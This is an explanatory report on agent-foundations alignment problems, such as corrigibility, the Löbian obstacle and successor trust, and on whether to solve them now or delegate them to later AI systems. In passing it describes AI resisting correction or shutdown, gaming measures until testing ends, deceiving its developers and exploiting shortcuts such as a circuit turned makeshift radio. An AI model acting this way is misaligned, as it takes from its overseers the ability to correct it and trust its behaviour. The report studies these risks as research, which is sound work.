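# Which alignment problems matter before superhuman self-modifying AI exists, and which only after

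## The problems, and four dates that matter for each

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Much of the theoretical work uses a stricter definition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Agent foundations is the theoretical branch of the field that studies what agents are and how they should reason, decide and change themselves. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of this research is mathematics and philosophy, and little of it involves running a neural network.

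A good part of alignment theory concerns reflective agents, which reason about their own reasoning and can act on the result, for example by changing themselves. Developers decide how to retrain an ordinary chatbot, and the model has no say. A reflective agent would make that choice itself, switching to another way of forming beliefs if it concluded that this would serve its goals better. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that, in principle, any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators, such as arms and fingers, could change its own source code. AI systems now help developers build the next generation of models, so the distinction is less clear than it was ten years ago. It still matters because theorists posed some alignment problems specifically for reflective agents, and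 these "reflective problems" are the ones people most often propose to leave for later.

### Five problems

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Warnings about AI systems that protect their goals apply only to systems that have goals, so a measure of goal-directedness would be useful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes taking the most random ways of behaving that would still reach a given score on the goal, and checking how well the best of them predicts what the system does. The better the prediction, the less likely the system scored well by accident.

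An ontology is a set of concepts for describing the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an AI uses to represent the world and those people use to state what they want. Soares and Fallenstein imagine rating an agent by how much diamond the world contains after it has acted, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent's model of the world uses quantum physics and has no atoms in it, somebody must work out which parts of the model count as diamond. Working out which parts count as "flourishing humans" will be harder.

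Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It isn't automatic, because an agent will usually do worse by its present goal if someone replaces that goal or switches the agent off. The standard toy problem is to find preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

A successor is a later version of an agent, or a new agent that it builds or approves. Fallenstein and Soares observe in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that an agent able to predict its successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor. An agent with a smarter successor therefore has to trust it on more general grounds. People have this problem with AI, and Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that AI systems would have it too, because an AI that could improve itself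 has reason to fear the more capable system that would result.

The Löbian obstacle is the successor problem for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent cannot approve a successor that relies on the agent's own proof system. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a consistent formal system of ordinary strength can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves.

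### Where the list came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. MIRI says in its 2024 strategy update that it began focusing on agent foundations in 2013.

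The first detailed work on the Löbian obstacle was Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). It modelled agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. The term is still used: a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them does not want to remove them from itself or its successors. Nobody would build the agents in the paper. They reason in first-order logic, which Yudkowsky admitted fits almost nothing in the real world outside a computer chip, and he described the exercise as very far from how a realistic AI would work. He wanted a formal starting point definite enough that people could say exactly what it failed to do.

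Soares and Fallenstein included the obstacle in a wider agenda the following year, along with corrigibility, the diamond problem and others. They chose problems that were tractable, neglected, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to early AI systems, rather than choosing by date. They expected the answers to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or in a hundred. They did put off half of the work, explaining why a practical system solves the problem it has to solve, until such a system exists. Theorists can start at once on the other half, which is stating precisely what that problem is.

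In 2019 two MIRI researchers reorganised the material. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, begin with a pair of imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game: he sits outside it, can hold all of it in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and consists of the same stuff, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can go wrong. Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups:

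- Decision theory is about how Emmy can weigh her options when her own choice is one more fact about the world. An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour can end up taking a five-dollar bill with a ten-dollar bill on offer, because it manages to prove that taking the ten would yield nothing.
- Embedded world-models are models that fit inside something much smaller than the world. Ontology mismatch belongs here, under the name of ontological crises.
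- Robust delegation is about making a more intelligent successor that still serves its maker's goals. Corrigibility, trust in a successor and the Löbian obstacle all fall in this group.
- Subsystem alignment is about parts of an agent that come to pursue goals of their own, sometimes because a search for good solutions has turned up a solution that is itself an agent.

Their list does not include measuring goal-directedness, though anyone who suspected a search had accidentally produced an agent would want to measure it.

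The problems are grouped by what makes Emmy's position hard, so some that seem likely to arise at very different times fall together. A person trying to build a helpful AI and an AI rewriting its own code are both cases of robust delegation, and Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first does not prefer to. Having a person trust an AI in this sense is a version of the alignment problem, and having an AI trust people is corrigibility, meaning that the AI is content to let them act as they choose. This may well be the right way to do the theory, but it does not settle which problems are urgent. Demski and Garrabrant did not try to settle that, since they treated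 their questions as an intellectual puzzle and left aside whether AI developers will need the answers.

Meanwhile AI developers had built the language models behind ChatGPT by training on enormous amounts of text, with no theory of agency to guide them. MIRI had moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, which Soares judged in 2020 to have "largely failed", and the institute concedes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Alignment research shifted toward these models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting the outputs of trained models. It lists 44 research outputs on sparse coding, a single technique for reading a network's internal activity, and four on tiling agents. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but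 the gap is large.

### Onset, decisive date, deadline and lead time

People usually argue about whether that gap is a mistake by asking whether a problem matters now or later, but that question mixes up four dates.

The year-2000 bug illustrates the four dates. Many old programs stored a year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The onset of a problem is when people can first observe it in a real system. For a bank, that might have been the day in the 1970s when it first entered a thirty-year mortgage. The decisive date is the date from which leaving the problem unsolved could determine whether things go well. For the bank that was 1 January 2000, and for the problems in this report it is whatever date settles whether AI goes well. The deadline is the last time anyone could still adopt a solution. If the bank allowed no changes to its software after October 1999, its deadline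 was that month. The lead time is how long it takes to find a solution, check it and put it into use. The latest safe time to start is the deadline minus the lead time, regardless of the onset.

The bank had the advantage of knowing its decisive date to the second, whereas nobody knows the dates for AI. When most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in the fall of 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years away, and one researcher's estimate was 52 years.

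A problem's onset could also come after its deadline, and anyone waiting for evidence of the problem would then get that evidence too late to use it. This could happen with one form of Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind the law and think they set in, roughly, at successively higher levels of optimisation power. The mildest is statistical, as when a coach picks basketball players on height alone and finds that they play less well than their height suggested. The last is adversarial, where something intelligent manipulates the measure and has good reason to wait until testing is over. The opposite order is also possible. A model today may group things differently from people without causing harm, and the mismatch may become decisive only when the model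 runs something important.

Someone who says the Löbian obstacle can wait may mean that no existing system runs into it, which is a claim about onset, or that it could do no great damage for some years, which is a claim about the decisive date. Both claims can be true even if the time to start work on it has already passed.

In this example with invented numbers, Problem A becomes decisive in 2034 and takes ten years to solve, while Problem B becomes decisive in 2028 and takes one year. For simplicity, each problem's deadline is the date it becomes decisive.

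| Invented example | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2033 | 2025 |
| Decisive date | 2034 | 2028 |
| Deadline | 2034 | 2028 |
| Lead time | 10 years | 1 year |
| Latest start | 2024 | 2027 |

Researchers should have started on A in 2024, three years before they needed to start on B. B looks more urgent only because people can already see it and it causes harm six years sooner. At the end of 2026, work on A is two years overdue, while work on B is still on schedule. A researcher who waits until A is visible will start in 2033 and finish in 2043. The assumption about deadlines was also lenient for A. If developers fix the basic design of the 2034 systems in 2031, the latest start for A moves back to 2021.

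This analysis depends on the lead times, which are the least certain numbers in any such table. For the Löbian obstacle, there is at least some history to estimate from. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had partial solutions in 2013. In 2025, Demski and colleagues gave basic tiling results for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but they call these results mathematical sketches and say they are a long way from yielding significant practical advice. There was still no usable answer after twelve years, but few people were looking for one, so the slow progress is weak evidence about what many people or AI systems could do.

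When the latest start for a problem has already passed, people can still solve it in time by shortening the lead time or postponing the decisive date. MIRI has mostly pursued postponement. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* reported that the institute had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. A halt would leave more years to solve the five problems, but would not itself solve any of them.

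Advocates of delegation hope to shorten the lead time by leaving research problems to later AI systems. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI able to reason as well as people do would treat changes to itself as one more decision under uncertainty. He therefore thinks researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably delegate it safely. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, hold that nobody can safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to deceive its programmers, and that delegating a crucial task is risky until people understand exactly what the task is. If they are right, people must work out part of the theory before AI systems can help, however fast those systems work.

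Much of this disagreement is about questions of fact. Does Löb's theorem limit the agents that people will build, or only agents that act on proofs? Do today's models have measurable goals, and do they protect them? Do models and people divide the world into the same concepts? Has the problem of trusting a successor already begun at companies where AI helps develop AI? Could AI systems supply the missing theory before the deadline, in a form people can check?

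## The case for leaving reflective problems to later AI systems

People often hand work to cleverer colleagues by judging the evidence about them, without proving anything. Christiano argued on Arbital that a good enough AI would choose its successors in the same way, so people don't need a special theory of successors before that AI exists.

### Judging a successor on its merits

Christiano imagines an agent, A, that shares our values and reasons as well as we do, in the sense that A's estimate of any particular empirical or mathematical quantity is as good as ours. He represents our values by a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is.

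Now suppose A is thinking about an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. B might be a new design, or it might be A itself after seeing more of the world. To decide whether B is a good idea, A has to estimate the expected value of U given that B exists:

E[U | B exists]

The value of B's existence is just another quantity that A, by assumption, estimates as well as we would, so A won't predictably rate B too high or too low. If B also maximises U, A's estimate will reflect that B's existence tends to be good, and if B would pursue something else, A is as likely as a person to detect that.

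Judging a successor therefore takes the same ability as judging anything else, so Christiano expects researchers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to leave it for A to solve.

The case for leaving the successor problem to a later AI system rests on a comparison between that system and people. If people are poor judges of the machines they build, the AI may be a poor judge too. But people working on the problem in advance would have the same weakness, so by handing it over they lose only the time they could have spent on it. Critics therefore can't refute the case just by showing that the problem is very hard. They have to show that it is harder for the AI than for us, or that the AI will get to it too late.

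A also doesn't need an axiom that its own beliefs are true. Christiano points out that people have no such axiom, and that whatever trust they have in themselves comes from seeing how often they have been right. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgments much as it treats a wise peer's, as evidence that new information can override. If it learns "I gave Y a probability of 49%, and Y is true", it starts believing Y. He admits that nobody has explained how an agent learns which sources to trust, but he thinks that question needs quite different techniques from the ones MIRI was using.

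### How sure does the agent have to be?

One objection is that a self-modifying AI needs extreme confidence in each change, because its successors could inherit any mistake. Christiano expects A to trade speed against safety as we would want, because it has our values and knows how reliable its own beliefs are. He takes more seriously the possibility that A would be rightly cautious, and therefore slow, while competitors let their systems' values drift and moved faster. But A is as good as people at assessing whether a system is reliable, so it can do this work too. Christiano guesses that doing the work early is "not too valuable".

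The guess depends partly on how many changes there will be. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing AI, ten improvements of 30% each multiply their efficiency by

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8

Such a system is so much better at designing AI than the original that it makes the earlier work on safe self-modification obsolete. Christiano therefore thinks the earlier work has to cover tens of changes at most, and that talk of "billions" of changes is misleading. He doesn't think a bug would be catastrophic before AI does most of the design work.

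The number of changes greatly affects how confident a project must be in each one. Suppose a project will accept a 3% risk that at least one change goes wrong, and that the changes fail independently. With a billion changes, each can have at most about a three in a hundred billion chance of failing, and probably only a proof could justify that much confidence. With thirty changes, the limit is about one in a thousand, which is still demanding but which testing might be able to establish.

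Christiano argues that even if thirty large changes are really thousands of small ones, a large package isn't bound to fail, because the failures of related changes are highly correlated. Developers can also save changes up and install them together whenever they would add 30% to the developers' speed. They then never work at less than 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed they could have had.

He also thinks the dangerous kind of bug is rare. It has to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing what the program optimises for, and the new system must then have a motive to hide it. The previous version can watch its successor work, listen to its arguments and check its output, which is easiest when the successor is only slightly better.

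The arithmetic does not show that a long chain of successors is safe. More changes will follow the first thirty, and the risks add up unless each generation gets better at checking the next. Christiano accepts this. According to Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he wants to leave the next generation in at least as good a position as people were in when they built it, and doesn't define success as ensuring that all future intelligences are aligned. Anyone who wants a guarantee for the whole chain will find his argument incomplete.

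### Could a mistake about reasoning become permanent?

The other objection concerns what an AI accepts as valid reasoning. Suppose its designers leave out a pattern of reasoning that people rely on, and the AI treats that pattern as an error. It then designs successors that reject the pattern too, and no later system corrects the mistake. On this view, people can't leave the choice of reasoning standards to an AI, because any AI they ask will apply the standards it already has.

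Christiano doubts this would happen to an AI that is good at making predictions. He thinks such an AI will provisionally adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic as well as the laws of nature. People have argued about the rules of logic and revised them to fit the facts. If human brains do have some rules built in, natural selection put them there without using logic. He agrees it would be interesting to know how a system learns to treat a pattern of reasoning as evidence, but suspects that researchers will have to find out anyway to build a human-level reasoner.

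This answer works better for arithmetic than for ethics. An AI that adds wrongly will make predictions that fail, but an AI with a bad way of weighing people's interests against each other may still predict everything correctly, including how much people will object. Christiano can reply that A already shares our values, but that depends on whether people managed to give A those values at the start.

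### Controllable AI first, foundations afterwards

Nobody knows how to build an agent that fully shares our values, and Christiano's research plan doesn't require one. Alex Zhu explained the plan in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. The aim is to build AI assistants that can compete with less safe systems and try only to help their operators. Developers would train them on short-term approval, roughly the rating a person would give each action on seeing it. An assistant needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would disapprove if it killed or manipulated them.

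Zhu illustrates the order of events with two countries in an AI arms race. Both know the danger, but neither wants to limit the power of its AI. They build controllable assistants, which help them negotiate a treaty. In the peace and stability that follow, people solve the foundational problems, such as those on MIRI's agenda, and build a provably safe AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning it can design and build a more capable successor that then does the same. In a grimmer version, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government, but people remain in control.

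In the peaceful scenario, AI assistants shorten the time needed to develop the theory, and the treaty delays the date by which it is needed. Without the treaty, the countries might have excellent assistants but no time to use them on the problems raised by Löb's theorem.

But the successor problem comes up well before the treaty. Developers start with a weak assistant and have many copies of it work together for longer than one could alone. They then train a successor to be stronger than the original assistant but weaker than the team, and repeat the process. The developers leave proofs for later and rely on the team to audit the successor's reasoning at random and severely punish any sign of subversion.

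Good intentions could still become distorted over a hundred rounds. Zhu answers that the developers should try to pass on corrigibility, which here means being aligned and extremely cautious about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. Christiano suspects that this property has a simple core and tends to strengthen itself, since a cautious agent tries to find its own mistakes. He would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if that were wrong.

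Zhu also concedes that a formal account of corrigibility and guarantees about an assistant's worst-case behavior might both need substantial progress on MIRI-style research. If so, some of that research must come before the peaceful period, because people need it to get there.

Later advocates have kept the idea of building a first system that helps solve the remaining alignment problems. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* aims only to align a system that can make more alignment progress than people can. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build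 the MVP first and use its help. The MVP might also help people build an aligned superintelligence that they couldn't build unaided.

That is a good reason to want an alignment MVP, but a weaker reason to put off other work while waiting for one. If people wait five years for AI to supply a theory and the AI turns out to be untrustworthy, they will have lost five years they would have spent working on the problem without it.

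### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

Someone could reject delegation and still think MIRI had picked the wrong theory to work on. Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety research at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, came close to that second view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an AI should form beliefs and make decisions. It included decision theory, ways to put probabilities on mathematical statements that would take too much computation to work out, and the successor problem.

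Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. Their best version was that developers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many design mistakes, and that even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes would lead to catastrophe, but he doubted that MIRI's research would prevent such mistakes.

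He put the chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He could find no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to design a real AI system or fix its faults. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers had found it a useful source of inspiration. He expected the work to be even less applicable if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble the machine learning of the day.

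The work also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Taking this into account too, Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so he lowered his estimate to 10%.

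The estimate partly reflects when Dewey expected failures to appear. If a lack of basic theory did expose AI developers to serious problems, he thought there was a good chance that earlier, weaker systems would fail in informative ways and that alignment researchers would notice. He was fairly sure, though, that some failures would appear only in very capable systems and so give no such warning.

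Despite his estimate of ten percent, Dewey wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out if he was wrong, and few other funders were likely to pay for it. His lower estimate isn't independent support for Christiano, though, because his view of the alternatives relied heavily on Christiano's writing. One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because it had received perhaps a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, so people had found fewer of its flaws. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticise easily, and that MIRI's would face many of the same difficulties. Both, for instance, need a way to stop a learned predictor from failing badly in new situations. He thought researchers should start with these shared difficulties and leave aside problems such as self-reference, decision theory and identifying an AI's ontology,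 although the last of these isn't specific to reflective agents.

Nate Soares, replying for MIRI in the comments, called Dewey's summary decent but changed its emphasis. He was concerned about decisions that look small early in the design process and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That decision was still causing security holes decades later.

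Soares didn't think AI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He expected that a careful team, if it failed, would most likely either never get its AI to work or see clearly that the AI was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Basic theory was meant to help with many such failures at once by showing developers how the system reasoned. He thought this theory would be especially hard to improvise late in development. He preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes to AIXI as examples of what theory can do, because AIXI had combined ideas that the field already used.

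The C example is an argument that developers may make the choices that matter before any AI can help. However, Soares gave no example of such a choice in a machine learning system, and Dewey's complaint was that nobody could connect the theory to such systems.

Open Philanthropy soon increased its funding for MIRI, from $500,000 in 2016 to $3.75 million over three years in 2017, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). One reason, quoted in MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The review answered some doubts about the quality of the work, but not the doubt about whether anyone could apply the theory.

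Dewey's doubts on that point have held up fairly well. Today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks, as he thought likely if advanced AI came soon. In an August 2026 comment on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an early contributor to agent foundations saw little connection between the field and the AI now under development, and called the field "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Others replied that very few people have seriously tried to find a simple theory of intelligence, and that physics also looked too messy for a simple theory before Newton.

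### What the case depends on

Delegation works only if the first capable systems share our values, or at least want to help and accept correction. If they don't, the rest of Christiano's argument works against people, because an agent with other goals will estimate very accurately whether a successor serves those goals and choose one that does. People might not be able to take the work back. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano said that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have nobody else to give the work to, and they may not be sure how things are going.

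This limits what people can delegate. They have to make the first system corrigible before they hand anything over, and they need some way to tell whether it has goals of its own and whether its concepts match theirs. The successor problem and the Löbian obstacle are better candidates for delegation.

The first AI systems may not have to be perfect. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not sure how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could still give AI systems other tasks, but not the one at issue here, making later AI systems trustworthy.

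The systems must also make good estimates about themselves and their successors. Christiano's definition covers every quantity, but a real AI could be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging whether a new design will stay loyal. Salib expects most AI systems capable of self-improvement to avoid it, but allows that some may lack the abilities needed to recognise the risk. A well-meaning AI with this weakness could sincerely approve a bad successor, and audits looking for deception would find none. If it knew its limits, it would hold back instead, which would cause delay. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that people could become complacent if the first handovers seemed to go well.

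The last requirement is enough time between the arrival of AI that can do the theory and the deadline for using it. A reader replying to the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to expect little time. Developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue or chip production and try again after a failure, but they have to judge alignment by opinion and may not get a second attempt. AI might therefore speed up the dangerous capabilities work first. Richard Ngo, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, warns that building automated alignment researchers is very similar to capabilities research, so the attempt could use up some of the time it was meant to save.

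Redwood Research puts the chance that AI systems would manage the risks at above 90%, perhaps with only a month's lead over rival projects and other outside dangers. That estimate assumes a good starting point and systems that aren't secretly working against people. Redwood also suggests that AI systems as able as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. At 30 times human speed, they could do two and a half years of human work in a month. If a theory would take people ten years, they would need to do seven and a half years of that work before the handover. Running more copies in parallel would reduce that figure, and waiting for people to check steps would increase it. If a treaty gave the same systems ten years instead of a month, they could do three centuries of human work, and it would hardly matter how early people had started.

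## The case for working on them before such systems exist

There are two separate arguments for working on reflective problems now. The first is that people who leave the work to capable AI will have waited too long. The second is that the theory concerns agents in general, including people, markets and language models, so it could be useful long before any AI rewrites itself. Someone who expects superhuman AI to take another fifty years has little reason to be moved by the first argument, but could still want the theory for today's systems.

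### MIRI's reasons for putting theory first

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the later alignment research, provided people could trust the results. They therefore concentrated on what people would need to know to build one minimal system that reasons reliably, rather than on solving all of alignment in advance. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of an alignment MVP, and the difference is mostly about how much theory people need before they build it.

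They thought people would need a fair amount, because tests can mislead. Their example is an evolutionary search, a program that repeatedly varies a design and keeps the best-scoring versions. It was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The design scored well, but presumably only while the computers were there. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find much stranger shortcuts, in situations its designers had never thought to test.

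A theory would let developers judge in advance whether a method ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein draw a comparison with chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows from the one before, whereas nothing on a chessboard dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out every possible move and reply as a tree and work backwards from the end of the game. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can explain what a shortcut approximates. MIRI wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for intelligence in general.

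The comparison is less encouraging for today's AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, combined a tree search with a neural network. Shannon's kind of theory explains the search but not the network's own reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that AI developers would produce the missing theory in the course of their normal work, because a system can be very capable despite a gap in its theoretical basis. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or betray the other, against an exact copy of itself. The copy will do whatever the agent does, so the agent does best by cooperating. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning will still betray its copy, because neither player's choice physically affects the other's. A system with this fault might still be smarter than people, so developers might not have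 to fix the fault to build it. Soares later said he would worry less if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system.

He was right about that, since developers have made language models very capable without such a theory. MIRI's other claim, that people probably can't align systems built this way, needs separate evidence.

### Flaws that pass to successors

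Soares and Fallenstein expected people to build a generally intelligent system that would then create a superintelligence or turn itself into one. The final system's behaviour would depend on how well the first one had reasoned about the changes. They thought this would be much harder to check than the behaviour of ordinary software. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general running an entire war would have far more freedom to devise plans nobody had foreseen.

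Not every flaw would spread, though. The flaws most likely to survive are those in the standard a system uses to judge changes to itself. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that can edit its own code has a reason to fix a bug that makes it miss winning moves, because the repaired version would win more often. But if a programmer has accidentally told it to lose, it has no reason to fix that mistake, because a version that tried to win would do worse by the program's own standard.

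Designing an AI to be unsure about human values doesn't remove this danger. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent could keep learning about values from observation while resisting any change to how it learns. If its designers told it to treat every purchase as proof that the buyer will benefit, it would conclude from watching gamblers that they need more casinos, and watching more gamblers would only make it more confident. Christiano replies that a first system sharing our values would judge successors as well as we would, but he assumes that the first system doesn't have such a flaw.

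An inherited flaw is permanent only if people can't correct it. Developers who notice a flaw in the fifth generation of a system can remove it from the sixth, as long as they still control the training. So the argument from inherited flaws assumes that at some point people will no longer be able to correct them.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. They argue that developers have to do all their testing before that point, but their methods have to work after it, and that if the methods fail, nobody will be left to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground for as long as they like, but they can't bring the probe back for repairs when something goes wrong in space.

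One reply is that weaker systems will fail first and people will learn from them, which is roughly what Dewey expected. This works if the lessons carry over to stronger systems, but Abram Demski, one of the two researchers behind *Embedded Agency*, gives a reason to worry that they won't. Describing his research in *Abram Demski*, a page from the AI safety training program MATS, he says that intelligent agents can break patterns that had otherwise held reliably, and often do so deliberately. For example, an employee, unlike a bridge, may well perform better when someone is watching.

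Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there is no second attempt, their argument shows only that people must have a solution in use before the point of no return, not when they must start working on it. AI systems could conceivably find the solution the year before. The argument also applies to more than reflective problems, since an AI that misunderstood "flourishing humans" could do irreversible damage without modifying its own code. To justify starting on the Löbian obstacle now, one also has to show that the work takes a long time and can't be sped up enough at the end.

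### Byrnes on the endgame

Steven Byrnes's *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023) argues for working on alignment problems before such systems exist. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "endgame" for the period that begins just before people start experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control, and continues afterward. He agrees that some work has to wait until then, since nobody can check each line of an AI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But he rejects the argument that the field should save its resources for the endgame because researchers will know more by then.

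Those researchers will be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy their AI soon, somebody less careful probably will. Byrnes doubts that a big budget would solve this, and he expects conceptual research in particular to take years however many people work on it. If it succeeds, other people still have to be convinced. Evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance slowly, partly because some opponents held out until they died. Byrnes complains that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins had dismissed basic safety arguments for years. A reader objected that Hawkins has reasons for his view, and slow agreement can be a sign that the critics have a point.

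Corrigibility shows how long a conceptual question can stay open. Soares and others posed it formally in 2015. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* describes two papers for a major AI conference in January 2026, one of which offers the first rigorous answer. The other proves that some alignment goals, such as aligning an AI to "all human values", are intractable even in favourable conditions. Corrigibility belongs to a narrow set of objectives that avoid this limit. Few people worked on the question in those ten years, so a larger effort might have been much quicker, though someone would still have had to state the question first.

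Byrnes's joke is about adding people, and adding AI may be different. An AI researcher that thinks thirty times faster than a person can get through a long chain of dependent steps sooner, which thirty additional people can't do. Fast AI could therefore shorten the time needed to find a theory, perhaps dramatically. It would do less to shorten the time developers need to understand the theory, agree that it is right and rebuild their systems around it. So his argument supports starting early on building agreement more strongly than it supports starting early on proving theorems.

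He has other reasons that don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Hints about safety can influence which kind of AI people develop, but only while several kinds are still possible. Once one approach is well known and nearly finished, no other is likely to catch up. Researchers may also see a problem clearly without knowing how to solve it. They might patch a prototype that reliably deceives them and only make it better at hiding its deception. Or they might discover that the right solution is to scrap the whole design and start again, but have no time to do it.

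Some people have suggested bringing the endgame forward so that the useful research can begin sooner. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for several years, because they would reach the same endgame without the work they could have done in the meantime.

One of his readers gave a better argument for hurrying. Suppose three companies have the most powerful models and one of them cares mainly about safety. If AI started automating research then, perhaps a third of the automated work would go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight such companies, still with only one focused on safety, and the share would be an eighth. The reader admitted that this assumes a lot, including that these AI systems could have original theoretical ideas about something as hard as deception. The argument also isn't a reason for theorists to stop working before the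 automation arrives.

Alignment research can start too early. A reader who strongly agreed with Byrnes thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn. Theorists who start before the technology is clear may study the wrong kind of agent, as MIRI may have done with its agents that act only on proofs.

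### How much of the theory has to be ready

Starting late on a theory that is useful only when complete is risky. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected four arguments for MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design and found that supporters and critics were often discussing different arguments.

| Argument | What the research has to produce | Does it need a finished mathematical theory? |
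|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with AI safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency, reasoning and choice | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | Yes |

The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend because it can hold even if other research would be more useful. Wei Dai, whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI, has argued that studying the subject helps people understand how an AI that makes decisions in a flawed way could go wrong.

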